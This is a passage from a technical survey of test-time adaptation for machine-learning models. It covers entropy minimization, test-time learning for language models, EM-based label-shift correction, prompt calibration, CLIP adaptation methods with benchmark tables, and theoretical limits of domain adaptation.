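Tent transfers poorly to text. Su, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation with Perturbation Consistency Learning*, applied it to XLM-R, a multilingual transformer, on question answering with noisy or foreign-language text. The average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 73.3 to 71.2 for the smaller version but rose from 77.4 to 78.1 for the larger one. They traced part of the problem to Tent's use of training mode, which makes batch normalization use the current batch. In a transformer, this mode also turns on dropout, which deletes activations at random and makes the predictions unstable. Results improved steadily as they lowered the dropout rate.

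Models that write long answers have a further problem, since each word they produce becomes part of the input for the next. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, therefore leave the answer alone and train on the question. Their method, TLM, lowers the perplexity of the input:

$$\mathcal{P}(x;\Theta) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1};\Theta)\right)$$

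where $x_1,\dots,x_T$ are the question's tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and $\Theta$ are the model's weights. If the model gives each token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. A medical question full of rare terms has a high perplexity for a general model.

Predicting questions better is useful only if it leads to better answers, which is the problem of rotations and dogs again. Hu and colleagues give the same kind of argument. After a small step of size $\eta$ on the question $x$, the log probability of the correct answer $y$ changes by approximately

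$$\eta\,\big[\nabla_\Theta \log P(x;\Theta)\big]^\top \nabla_\Theta \log P(y \mid x;\Theta)$$

They computed this inner product for 400 batches of 50 questions with known answers, and it was non-negative in 98.75% of the batches. The figure could be lower for single questions, since each batch combines 50.

TLM skips questions with a perplexity below $e^3$, or about 20, because training on easy ones adds little and can do harm. It weights the rest in proportion to their perplexity. The updates use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 addition has about 66,000 adjustable values instead of 16.8 million. After adapting to specialist subjects, models updated with LoRA kept more of their mathematical ability than models with fully updated weights.

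The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024. Answers are scored from 0 to 1 with ROUGE-Lsum, which measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. The online version updates the model once every 100 questions as it answers them, and the other two methods use the offline setting.

| Subject | No adaptation | Tent | TLM | TLM, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.245 | 0.078 | 0.321 | 0.279 |
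| Agriculture | 0.083 | 0.007 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Medicine | 0.127 | 0.011 | 0.237 | 0.134 |
| Finance | 0.233 | 0.037 | 0.324 | 0.246 |

Tent makes the answers much worse, whereas TLM improves them. The online gains, which are the relevant ones for a live service, are much smaller in medicine and finance, at 5% to 6%. Llama 2 13B gained only 16% in finance, less than the minimum of 20% stated in the abstract for specialist subjects. ROUGE also measures wording rather than truth, so some of the gain could come from answers of a more suitable length or style.

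GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is a stricter test because its answers are exact. Training on the questions alone raised Llama 3.2 3B's score from 77.6% to 91.0%, a surprisingly large gain. The other three models gained between 0.5 and 4.6 points. On the strongest of them, Qwen2.5 7B, TLM reached 84.2% and Tent 84.6%, so entropy minimization does not always damage a language model. Selecting difficult questions contributed little to the scores, but in the online setting it reduced the number of gradient computations from 5,000 to 1,514.

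### Confidence and correctness

All these methods rely on a correlation between correctness and either confidence or success on the auxiliary task. That correlation can be weak even where a method works. Across the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-100-C, Tent lowered both entropy and the true loss in most cases, but the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22. The size of the drop in entropy is therefore a poor guide to how much the predictions have improved.

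The assumption is less likely to hold when the data shift between styles or photograph collections. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Alignment and Uniformity for Test Time Adaptation*, trained ResNet-18 on all but one of the domains in each of four datasets and tested it on the one left out. The table gives accuracy (%). SHOT-IM is SHOT with only the information-maximization loss.

| Method | PACS | Office-Home | VLCS | DomainNet | Average |
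|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 39.0 | 64.2 |
| Recomputed statistics | 82.8 | 62.3 | 64.3 | 37.8 | 61.8 |
| Tent | 84.9 | 63.8 | 67.4 | 39.0 | 63.8 |
| Pseudo-labels | 84.6 | 60.2 | 68.9 | 35.2 | 62.3 |
| SHOT-IM | 82.6 | 63.4 | 64.9 | 39.5 | 62.6 |

On average, all four methods did worse than the unadapted network. Tent's loss comes entirely from VLCS, which combines four photograph collections. The recomputed statistics seem to cause the damage there, since the entropy step recovers 3 of the 8 points lost. The results for pseudo-labels fit the assumption better. Pseudo-labels helped on PACS, where the network started at 82% accuracy. Compared with recomputed statistics, they did the most harm on DomainNet, where the network started at 39% and most of its predictions were wrong.

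In *Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, Lu and Nemati (2025) derived an upper limit on the error when a model adapts using an auxiliary task. For a yes-or-no question, the best classifier that the adapted features allow has an error of at most half of $H(Y_m \mid Y_s)$, the uncertainty in bits that remains about the main label once the auxiliary label is known. If 0.2 bits remain, the error is at most 10%. Low remaining uncertainty is sufficient for a low error but not necessary. For example, predicting a randomly chosen rotation can help even though the rotation gives no information about the object in a picture, which makes the limit no better than guessing.

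Lu and Nemati built an auxiliary task closer to the main one. The network fills in hidden entries of an intensive-care record, favoring those that matter most to the prediction. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model ranks a patient who will need a ventilator above one who will not. Their method raised the AUC from 75.3% to 77.2% on a public dataset from another hospital, and from 84.0% to 85.0% on later patients from the hospital that supplied the training data. On those later patients, seven of the eight earlier methods they tried lowered the AUC, including Tent and rotation-style test-time training adapted to records.

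## Correcting inputs, prompts and outputs around a frozen network

Tent and test-time training change a network's weights, so they need access to those weights and enough memory to compute gradients. An operator who uses a model through a web service usually has neither. For these black-box models, Liang and colleagues describe methods that adjust the predictions after they leave the network. Other methods change the image or the prompt before it goes in. Neither approach changes the trained weights, so the operator can undo a bad correction by switching it off.

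### Correcting for new class frequencies

Medical researchers often train a classifier on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, although few of the people it will later assess are sick. This mismatch is a case of label shift. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) shows how to correct the predictions without retraining.

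Write $\pi^S_c$ for the frequency of class $c$ in the source data, which statisticians call its prior probability, and $\pi^T_c$ for its frequency in the target data. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of an input within a class under each distribution:

$$p_S(x \mid c) = \frac{p_S(c \mid x)\,p_S(x)}{\pi^S_c}, \qquad p_T(x \mid c) = \frac{p_T(c \mid x)\,p_T(x)}{\pi^T_c}$$

Under label shift each class looks the same as before, so the two left-hand sides are equal. Equating the right-hand sides shows that $p_T(c \mid x)$ is the classifier's own probability times $\pi^T_c/\pi^S_c$ times $p_S(x)/p_T(x)$. The last factor is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities have to sum to 1:

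$$p_T(c \mid x) = \frac{(\pi^T_c/\pi^S_c)\;p_S(c \mid x)}{\sum_j (\pi^T_j/\pi^S_j)\;p_S(j \mid x)}$$

Suppose half the training patients were sick, and the classifier gives a new patient a 0.60 probability of disease. If only 10% of patients in the clinic are sick, the weight for "sick" is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the weight for "healthy" is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Multiplying the classifier's probabilities, 0.60 and 0.40, by these weights gives 0.12 and 0.72. The corrected probability of disease is 0.12/0.84 = 0.14, which changes the prediction from sick to healthy.

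The correction is less likely to reverse a confident prediction. With the same frequencies, a predicted probability of 0.99 becomes 0.92. The correction may therefore have little effect when the classes are well separated, as *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* notes.

With two classes, the correction adds a constant to the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration* uses this form. Malignant cases made up 26.1% of the development data and 47.8% of the test data, so the correction adds 0.95 to the log-odds of malignancy, which raises a prediction of 50% to 72%. The correction lowered the expected calibration error by 39%, but it used the true malignancy rate among the test patients, which an operator without labels would have to estimate.

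### Estimating the class frequencies without labels

Saerens and colleagues estimate the target frequencies with expectation-maximization (EM), a general procedure for fitting a model when part of the data is missing. Here the missing part is the labels. The estimate starts at the source frequencies, $\hat\pi^{(0)}_c = \pi^S_c$, and the procedure repeats two steps over the $N$ target inputs:

$$\hat p^{(s)}(c \mid x_k) = \frac{(\hat\pi^{(s)}_c/\pi^S_c)\;p_S(c \mid x_k)}{\sum_j (\hat\pi^{(s)}_j/\pi^S_j)\;p_S(j \mid x_k)}, \qquad \hat\pi^{(s+1)}_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\hat p^{(s)}(c \mid x_k)$$

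The first step corrects every prediction with the current estimate, and the second averages the corrected predictions to get a new estimate. Each round raises the likelihood of the target data until the estimate stops changing.

For example, a classifier trained on balanced classes might give every patient a probability of disease of either 0.8 or 0.2. Half the training patients got 0.8, but only 30% of the patients in the clinic do, so the average prediction there is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Correcting the predictions for a disease rate of 38% and averaging them again gives 31%. The next round gives 26%, and the estimate eventually settles at 16.7%. At that disease rate, 0.167 × 0.8 + 0.833 × 0.2 = 30% of patients should get a prediction of 0.8, which matches the clinic. The average of the uncorrected predictions, 38%, is more than twice the correct rate.

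An older method uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier predicts each class for examples of each true class, measured on labelled data. The method counts the predicted classes on the target data, then solves linear equations for the class frequencies that would produce those counts. In the example, it also gives 16.7%.

The two methods differ somewhat on real data. Saerens and colleagues trained small neural networks on balanced classes and applied them to data in which one class made up 20%. The table shows the results on three medical datasets.

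| Dataset | EM estimate of the 20% | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, EM | Accuracy, true frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

EM recovers most of the accuracy that the true frequencies would give. The gain is small for breast cancer, where the uncorrected classifier was already right in 91% of cases. In an experiment with artificial data, the estimates were nearly as good with 100 target cases as with 1,000, but they worsened when the classifier had less training data. The quality of the classifier's probabilities therefore mattered more than the amount of target data.

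Correcting for a shift that has not happened can do slight harm. On artificial data with unchanged frequencies, EM lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend testing first whether the frequencies have changed. The log-likelihood ratio between the estimated and the original frequencies is

$$\Lambda = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\sum_c \frac{\hat\pi_c}{\pi^S_c}\,p_S(c \mid x_k)$$

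If nothing has changed, $2\Lambda$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of classes. In the clinic example, 100 patients give $2\Lambda$ = 16.5, well above the 6.6 needed for significance at the 1% level. Twenty patients in the same proportions give 3.3, which is too low to justify a correction.

EM relies on calibrated probabilities. If a classifier's predictions for a class average 55% on source data where the true share is 50%, EM will estimate a shift even when there is none. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) therefore combines EM with a calibration step that also removes this bias. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still counts EM and the confusion-matrix approach as the state of the art. It adds that the classifier must also be reasonably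 accurate, a condition that later work on EM rarely mentions.

The assumption that each class still looks the same after the shift matters more than any of this. Ahmed, Rahaman and colleagues (2026), in *The dashboard says “perfect”*, trained detectors of network attacks on traffic from 2017 and applied them to traffic from 2018. Harmless traffic fell from 44.9% to 28.5% of the data, but EM estimated that it had risen to 75.0%. The attackers' tools had changed, so the detectors classified most attacks of some types as harmless, and these errors inflated EM's estimate. The correction lowered macro-F1 (a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms, averaged over classes) from 0.318 to 0.295. When the detectors were trained on 2018 traffic and applied to 2017 traffic, it lowered macro-F1 from 0.372 to 0.220. The likelihood-ratio test does not prevent this error, because it assumes that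 only the frequencies can change.

On a live stream the frequencies can also change from one minute to the next. ROID, a method described in *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023), estimates them from the average prediction $\hat p$ over the current batch and smooths the result:

$$\bar p = \frac{\hat p + \gamma}{1+\gamma N_c}$$

where $N_c$ is the number of classes and $\gamma$ sets the amount of smoothing. With two classes and $\gamma = 0.1$, an average of 90/10 becomes 83/17. The smoothing is strong when a batch looks balanced, so that small accidental differences favour no class.

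### Language-model prompts that favour one answer

A language model can classify text from a prompt that describes the task and perhaps gives a few examples. The wording and the examples often make one answer more likely regardless of the text. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) measures this bias by replacing the text with a meaningless input such as "N/A", for which a fair prompt should give every class the same probability. Its method, contextual calibration, then divides each class's probability in later predictions by the probability that class got for "N/A", and rescales the results to sum to 1.

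Suppose the model assigns 70% to "positive" and 30% to "negative" for the meaningless input, and 60% and 40% for a film review. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for the meaningless input gives 0.86 and 1.33. Rescaled to sum to one, these become 39% and 61%, so the answer changes from "positive" to "negative". This is the class-frequency correction with a source prior of 70/30 and a target prior of 50/50, except that the source prior comes from the prompt instead of the training labels.

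The gains were large for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. On AGNews, where the task is to name the topic of a news story, the 175-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 85.9% with four examples in the prompt. The standard deviation across choices of examples fell from 10.9 to 1.3 points. On TREC, where the task is to sort questions by the kind of answer they need, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 69.7%. With eight examples on TREC, accuracy rose from 45.6% to 66.9%, but the results became less stable, with the standard deviation rising from 4.0 to 6.5 points.

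A meaningless input used to measure a model's bias can introduce a bias of its own. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives an example from QNLI, a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When both are replaced with "N/A", the two texts are identical, so the model tends to predict a match. Correcting for that prediction then penalizes the same answer on every real input. Replacing "N/A" with random words did not solve the problem. Batch Calibration instead averages the predictions over a batch of real inputs and divides by that average.

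EM and Batch Calibration therefore adjust the same predictions in opposite directions. If a model labels 80% of reviews as positive, EM treats this as evidence that most reviews are positive and moves borderline cases further towards "positive". Batch Calibration treats it as bias in the prompt and moves them towards "negative". The right choice depends on whether the classes are balanced, which is impossible to determine from the predictions alone.

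### Class prototypes and similar inputs

Multiplying probabilities cannot help if the features have moved. A method can instead replace the last layer of the network, which compares the features with one weight vector, or template, per class. Iwasawa and Matsuo (2021), in *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization*, update these templates with a method called T3A:

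1. Start a collection for each class with the original template, scaled to length 1.
2. Classify the new image with the original layer, and add its features, also scaled to length 1, to the collection of the predicted class.
3. In each collection, keep only a fixed number of entries, those with the lowest prediction entropy.
4. Average each collection to get the new template, or prototype.
5. Classify the image by its dot product with the new prototypes.

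Suppose the template for dogs is (1, 0) and the one for cats is (0, 1), and a change from photographs to drawings has rotated the features. The original layer has already classified a dog at (0.8, 0.6) and a cat at (−0.6, 0.8) correctly. The next image is a dog at (0.6, 0.8), which the original layer misclassifies as a cat. T3A adds it to the cat collection, whose average, with the template included, becomes (0, 0.87), while the dog average is (0.9, 0.3). The image scores 0.78 for "dog" and 0.69 for "cat", so T3A classifies it correctly despite the wrong entry. More wrong entries would make the prototypes drift, which is why T3A has an entropy filter.

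T3A needs no gradients and adds only one more pass through the last layer. With ResNet-50 it raised average accuracy by 1.5 points over four datasets that include PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, and it also gave significant gains with nine other networks. To measure how much a better last layer could help, Iwasawa and Matsuo retrained it with target labels. On VLCS, this raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.9%, most of the way to the 84.7% they reached by retraining the whole network. T3A's pseudo-labels recover only a small part of such gains.

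LAME, from Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, leaves even the last layer alone. It changes only the predictions for a batch, so that they stay close to the network's output but agree among images with similar features. If $q_{ic}$ is the network's probability of class $c$ for image $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is positive when images $i$ and $j$ are neighbours in feature space, the method repeats the update

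$$z_{ic} \;\propto\; q_{ic}\,\exp\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,z_{jc}\Big)$$

until the corrected probabilities $z$ stop changing. If an image gets 45% "dog" and 55% "cat" and has three neighbours at 90% "dog", each with a weight of 1, the first update gives 0.45 × e^2.7 = 6.70 for "dog" and 0.55 × e^0.3 = 0.74 for "cat". The probability of "dog" rises to 90%.

Boudiaf and colleagues designed LAME to be conservative because they had found other methods sometimes failed catastrophically with settings chosen for a different scenario. LAME should help most when many images in a batch share a class, since an image's neighbours are then more likely to belong to the same class as it does. It can also spread a mistake across a group of similar images, but the mistake doesn't carry over to later batches.

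### Moving an image towards the training distribution

Diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA), which Jin Gao and colleagues proposed in 2022, corrects the image before the classifier receives it. It uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. The developer trains this network only on source images, so its outputs tend to look like them.

DDA first adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the input image $x_0$:

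$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of steps $t$ grows. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$ the image and the noise each have a weight of 0.71. The noise covers the fine pattern of the corruption, along with some fine detail of the object. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step and fills in detail of the kind it learned from source images.

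Without further guidance, the diffusion model could produce a sharp picture of a different object. After each step, DDA therefore compares low-resolution versions of the emerging image and the input, and adjusts the emerging image to reduce the difference. The broad shapes and colours come from the input, and the fine detail from the diffusion model.

Preserving an image's broad shapes and colours while replacing its fine detail suits noise and other fine-grained corruptions. Fog and low contrast alter the broad shapes and colours, so the guidance tends to preserve these corruptions. Replacing detail also risks misclassification when the class depends on that detail, as with two similar bird species or a small lesion in a scan. As a precaution, DDA classifies both the original and the generated image and averages the probabilities.

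Because DDA treats every image separately, neither the order of the images nor the mix of classes affects it. It takes a lot of computation, since every denoising step runs a network that is usually larger than the classifier. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, timed a related method, DiffTPT, which uses a diffusion model to generate 32 variations of each image in ten steps. DiffTPT took 21 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, or about two thirds of a second per variation. Most methods that use neither gradients nor diffusion took 0.10 to 0.15 seconds per image in the same tests. Diffusion models can also clean images that an attacker has manipulated.

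### Adapting CLIP through prompts, caches and votes

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which its developers trained together on pairs of images and captions. To classify an image into $K$ classes, the operator writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The text encoder turns it into a vector $t_c$, the image encoder turns the image into a vector $z$, and CLIP compares the two by the cosine of the angle between them:

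$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(z,t_c)/\gamma)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(z,t_j)/\gamma)}$$

With the temperature $\gamma$ at 0.01, a cosine of 0.28 for "dog" and 0.26 for "cat" gives probabilities of 88% and 12%. Small movements of either vector can therefore change the answer. Because the classes are only texts, the operator can change them without retraining and can adapt the classifier by adjusting only the text side.

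Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) does this for each image separately. It replaces the words "a photo of a" with four adjustable vectors and proceeds as follows in the version that Huang and colleagues tested:

1. Make 63 randomly altered copies of the image and classify all 64 versions, or views.
2. Keep the tenth with the lowest entropy.
3. Average the predictions of these views and take one gradient step on the four vectors to lower the entropy of the average.
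4. Classify the original image with the new prompt, and reset the prompt.

TPT uses MEMO's loss with a confidence filter added. Both encoders stay frozen, but the gradient still has to pass through the text encoder, so TPT needs 3.80 GiB of memory, compared with 0.75 GiB for CLIP alone.

PromptAlign adds feature alignment to this procedure. It puts adjustable vectors into both encoders and, in several layers of the image encoder, penalizes differences between the views' token statistics and stored statistics from ImageNet. It starts with prompts that an earlier method, MaPLe, trains on a few labelled images per class, so a comparison with plain CLIP is uneven. On severely corrupted images, CLIP was 25.5% accurate, MaPLe's prompts alone reached 27.6%, MaPLe's prompts with TPT reached 27.8%, and PromptAlign reached 28.8%. About two thirds of PromptAlign's gain over CLIP therefore came from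 the labelled training.

ZERO drops the gradient step. It makes the same kind of views, keeps those with the most confident predictions, and counts each as one vote for its most likely class. The name refers to a temperature of zero, which turns each prediction into a single vote.

TDA learns from earlier images instead of altered copies. It keeps a cache with the features of up to three confidently classified images per class, and adds a bonus to a class when the new image resembles the images stored for it:

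$$s_c = 100\cos(z,t_c) + 2\sum_{i\in\mathrm{cache}(c)}\exp\big(-5\,(1-\cos(z,z_i))\big)$$

A stored image with a cosine of 0.9 adds 1.21, which outweighs a lead of 0.01 in the cosine with the text, while one with a cosine of 0.5 adds only 0.16. A second, negative cache holds images with less certain predictions and lowers the scores of classes that CLIP tends to confuse. OnZeta also carries information from one image to the next, but it does so by keeping a running estimate of the class frequencies from CLIP's predictions and adjusting later predictions to it.

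### The TTABC benchmark

Developers had tested these methods on different datasets with different settings. Huang and colleagues put more than 20 of them into one code base, called TTABC, and compared them on four kinds of shift. The natural shifts come from ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. The fine-grained shifts come from ten specialized collections, such as aircraft models, pet breeds and satellite images. The corruptions come from ImageNet-C at the worst severity. Label shift comes from streams in which images of the same class arrive together.

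The table gives the average accuracy (%) of selected methods with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. TPS learns one correction vector for each class text. DoTA and BCA keep running statistics of the features in each class. Tent, BATCLIP and DeYO update normalization layers, so they do not leave the network frozen.

| Method | Natural | Fine-grained | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no adaptation | 57.20 | 63.76 | 25.51 |
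| TPT | 59.91 | 64.99 | 25.55 |
| PromptAlign | 60.91 | 64.70 | 28.75 |
| TPS | 63.01 | 65.17 | 27.43 |
| ZERO | 60.93 | 64.11 | 22.95 |
| TDA | 58.50 | 66.49 | 27.86 |
| OnZeta | 59.86 | 69.39 | 29.38 |
| DoTA | 62.53 | 65.90 | 25.81 |
| BCA | 57.56 | 63.18 | 3.93 |
| Tent | 57.55 | 64.29 | 26.94 |
| BATCLIP | 57.46 | 64.10 | 30.91 |
| DeYO | 57.86 | 64.33 | 34.98 |

All the results come from a single random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. On natural shifts, methods that make small corrections to the class vectors score highest, and ZERO, which involves no learning, does slightly better than TPT. Part of TPS's lead comes from its class texts, which include descriptions that GPT-4 wrote, rather than from adaptation. On ImageNet-A, TPS reached 52.0% with a learning rate so low that it hardly adapted, compared with 47.9% for CLIP and 48.1% for TPT at the same rate.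 TPS usually scores 58.4% there, so the texts may account for about 4 of the 10.6 points it gains over CLIP.

On fine-grained classes, the five best methods all carry information from one image to the next. Altered copies of one aircraft image contain little information about how other aircraft differ, whereas a cache gradually fills with examples of each aircraft model. The averages depend a good deal on the satellite images, where TDA raised accuracy from 42.0% to 54.1%, compared with an average gain of 1.7 points on the other nine collections. OnZeta still gained 4.5 points on those nine, although it used seven text templates per class while most methods used one.

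Updating the normalization layers works best on corrupted images. DeYO, which does this, gained 9.5 points over CLIP on corruptions, but only 0.7 on natural shifts and 0.6 on fine-grained classes. Noise and blur change the activation statistics that these layers control. Updating more of the network did not help further. BATCLIP updates both encoders and scored 4 points lower than DeYO. Panda raised Tent's score from 26.9% to 31.8% with a correction much like contextual calibration. It shuffles the patches of an image, which destroys the object but keeps the corruption, and uses the predictions for the shuffled image to measure the bias the corruption causes.

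Methods that rely on altered copies of an image do badly when the image is noisy. TPT's average accuracy on corruptions equals CLIP's, but on Gaussian noise TPT scored 8.9%, compared with 13.3% for CLIP and 3.8% for ZERO. A method can also collapse without changing any weights. BCA raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 47.9% to 56.1%, but on Gaussian noise its accuracy was about 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Its running statistics probably included so many wrong predictions that they became useless.

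In *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation*, Zeng, Bao and colleagues (2026) propose a reason why caches and prompts help little on corrupted images. These methods rely on CLIP's initial predictions, but corruption rotates the image vectors away from the text vectors, so a picture of a dog can end up nearer to "bird". Image vectors also encode backgrounds, and a blue background can cause the same error. Their method, SubTTA, updates the normalization layers to realign the image vectors with the text vectors, then removes the components that lie outside the main directions of the class texts. In their own tests on ImageNet-C, it reached 32.2% accuracy, compared with 30.1% for BATCLIP, 26.2% for TDA and 24.5% for CLIP. ZERO scored 24.9% in these tests, slightly better than CLIP, so its poor result in TTABC may depend partly on the implementation.

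Huang and colleagues repeated most of the comparison with a ResNet-50 image encoder and found the rankings largely unchanged, with the clear exception of the normalization-layer methods. BATCLIP's accuracy was 3.2% on corrupted images, compared with 11.3% for CLIP, and 23.9% on fine-grained classes, compared with 55.9%. Huang and colleagues report no ResNet-50 results for DeYO. The evidence for adapting normalization layers on corrupted images therefore depends on the vision transformer results.

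### Views, gradient steps and resets

TTABC also measures the effect of the altered copies, or views, separately from the effect of learning. On ImageNet-A, raising the number of gradient steps from 1 to 20 lifted TPT from 52.0% to 56.1% and increased its running time from 1,546 to 23,943 seconds. TPS gained only 0.7 points from the extra steps. With a single step, raising the number of views added 3.8 points for TPT and 7.5 for TPS. Keeping only the most confident tenth of the views, rather than all of them, added 3.0 points for TPT and 7.7 for TPS.

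Huang and colleagues conclude that the views matter more than the optimization. This is clearly right for TPS, but for TPT, more views and more steps improve accuracy by about the same amount, and views are preferable mainly because twenty steps take so long. The kind of view also matters. TPS reached 62.0% accuracy on ImageNet-A with simple random crops and flips, compared with 58.5% with AugMix, the more elaborate alterations that most of these methods use by default.

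The confidence filter works because the model tends to be more accurate here when it is more confident. Across batches, average entropy had a correlation of −0.93 with accuracy. Even so, as Tent's results showed, the size of a drop in entropy is a poor measure of how much an update has improved the predictions.

TPT resets its prompt after every image. When Huang and colleagues removed the resets, accuracy on ImageNet-A was 50.6% over the first 500 images, 17.4% over the third 500 and 3.3% at the end of the stream. When they kept the entropy loss but used the true labels to select only views that CLIP classified correctly, accuracy stayed around 60% or higher to the end. Replacing a fifth of these views with misclassified ones lowered accuracy only slightly, but replacing half made it fall below 2% within 1,000 images. Misclassified views therefore caused the collapse, but only when they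 made up a large enough share of the views used.

HisTPT, which keeps a memory of earlier images and prompts, avoided the collapse without resets, but it averaged 47.8% on ImageNet-A, compared with 47.9% for CLIP. Caches are less sensitive than online prompts to the order of the images, but order still affects them somewhat. TDA scored 49.5% on ImageNet-A when the images easiest for CLIP came first, and 48.1% when they came last.

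### Streams in which one class follows another

On streams where images of the same class arrive together, most CLIP methods had accuracy close to the unadapted model's. They did not collapse as Tent does on such streams, perhaps because the class texts keep the classes from drifting. But they also gained little from the ordering, even though a run of similar images is strong evidence about the class of the next one.

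StatA uses that evidence by classifying a whole batch jointly. It describes each class by the mean and spread of its image features, and ties these statistics to the class text so that a class with few images cannot drift far. MOON also classifies batches jointly, and adjusts to the class frequencies in each batch. In the most extreme stream, where all the images of one class arrive before the next class begins, StatA reached 53.5% and MOON 71.0%, and both did better as the classes became more concentrated. Jiazhen Huang and Zhiming Liu helped develop both MOON and TTABC, so an independent comparison would be useful. Both methods need a full batch before they can classify any image, so they don't work for a system that must react to each image as it arrives.

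## Which shifts reward matching and which punish it

Recomputing the normalization statistics raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C by more than ten points but lowered it on ImageNet-V2. The network and method were the same, so the difference must come from the shift. Matching aligns the overall feature distributions, but the task head's boundaries work only if each class's features return to where they were in the source data.

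### Equal overall distributions with misplaced classes

The overall feature distribution is a sum over classes, $p(z) = \sum_y p(y)\,p(z \mid y)$. Many combinations of class frequencies $p(y)$ and per-class feature distributions $p(z \mid y)$ give the same sum, so matching $p(z)$ does not determine either of them.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single feature. Source values are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 belong to class 1. Target values are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 belong to class 1. A classifier that assigns class 1 to everything between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors on either set.

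Subtracting 2 from every target value gives the target data exactly the same distribution of values as the source data. But class 1 occupies the upper half of that range in the source data and the lower half in the target data. Any prediction at a given point is right for one set and wrong for the other, so a classifier's error rates on the two sets add up to 100%. A frozen classifier that had learned to predict class 1 above −0.5 would be right on half of the target values before the matching and wrong on all of them after it.

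A well-known bound shows where the guarantee is lost. Apart from a term for sampling error, it is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda^*$$

where $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the source and target errors of a classifier $h$, and $d(S,T)$ measures the difference between the two feature distributions. The last term, $\lambda^*$, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier of the permitted kind can reach. Matching reduces $d$, but it can raise $\lambda^*$ at the same time. In the example, $\lambda^*$ goes from 0 to 1. An operator cannot observe this, because measuring $\lambda^*$ requires target labels.

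When the class frequencies differ, matching the feature distributions perfectly makes errors unavoidable. Suppose half of the source data and one eighth of the target data are positive. If the feature distributions are identical, any classifier predicts "positive" for the same share $q$ of both sets. The source error is at least $|q - 0.5|$ and the target error at least $|q - 0.125|$, so they add up to at least 37.5%. A classifier with almost no source error must therefore be wrong on more than a third of the target data. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that closer alignment raises the lower bound on the joint error when class frequencies differ.

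### What unlabelled data cannot guarantee

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked which assumptions would guarantee success for a learner with labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. They considered three common ones:

- **Covariate shift:** the correct label for a given input is the same in both distributions.
- **Similar inputs:** no region on which two permitted classifiers could disagree holds a much larger share of one distribution than of the other.
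- **A shared classifier:** some classifier, from a limited family that the learner knows, has a low error on both distributions.

Similar inputs and a shared classifier together guarantee a low target error even for a learner that ignores the target data, so the guarantee already covers a frozen model. Covariate shift combined with only one of these assumptions gives no such guarantee. For any learner and any sample size, some target labelling satisfies covariate shift and the added assumption but gives the learner an error of at least 50% with a probability of at least one half.

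A simple example shows why covariate shift helps so little. The source inputs are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.99, all with label 0. The target inputs are 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 1, all with label 1. The inputs are similar, because the two sets are almost equally dense in every interval. Covariate shift also holds, because no input occurs in both sets and so none has conflicting labels. A learner trained only on label 0 will predict 0 for every target input and be wrong each time. If the target labels had all been 0, the learner would have received the same data, so no learner could tell the two cases apart.

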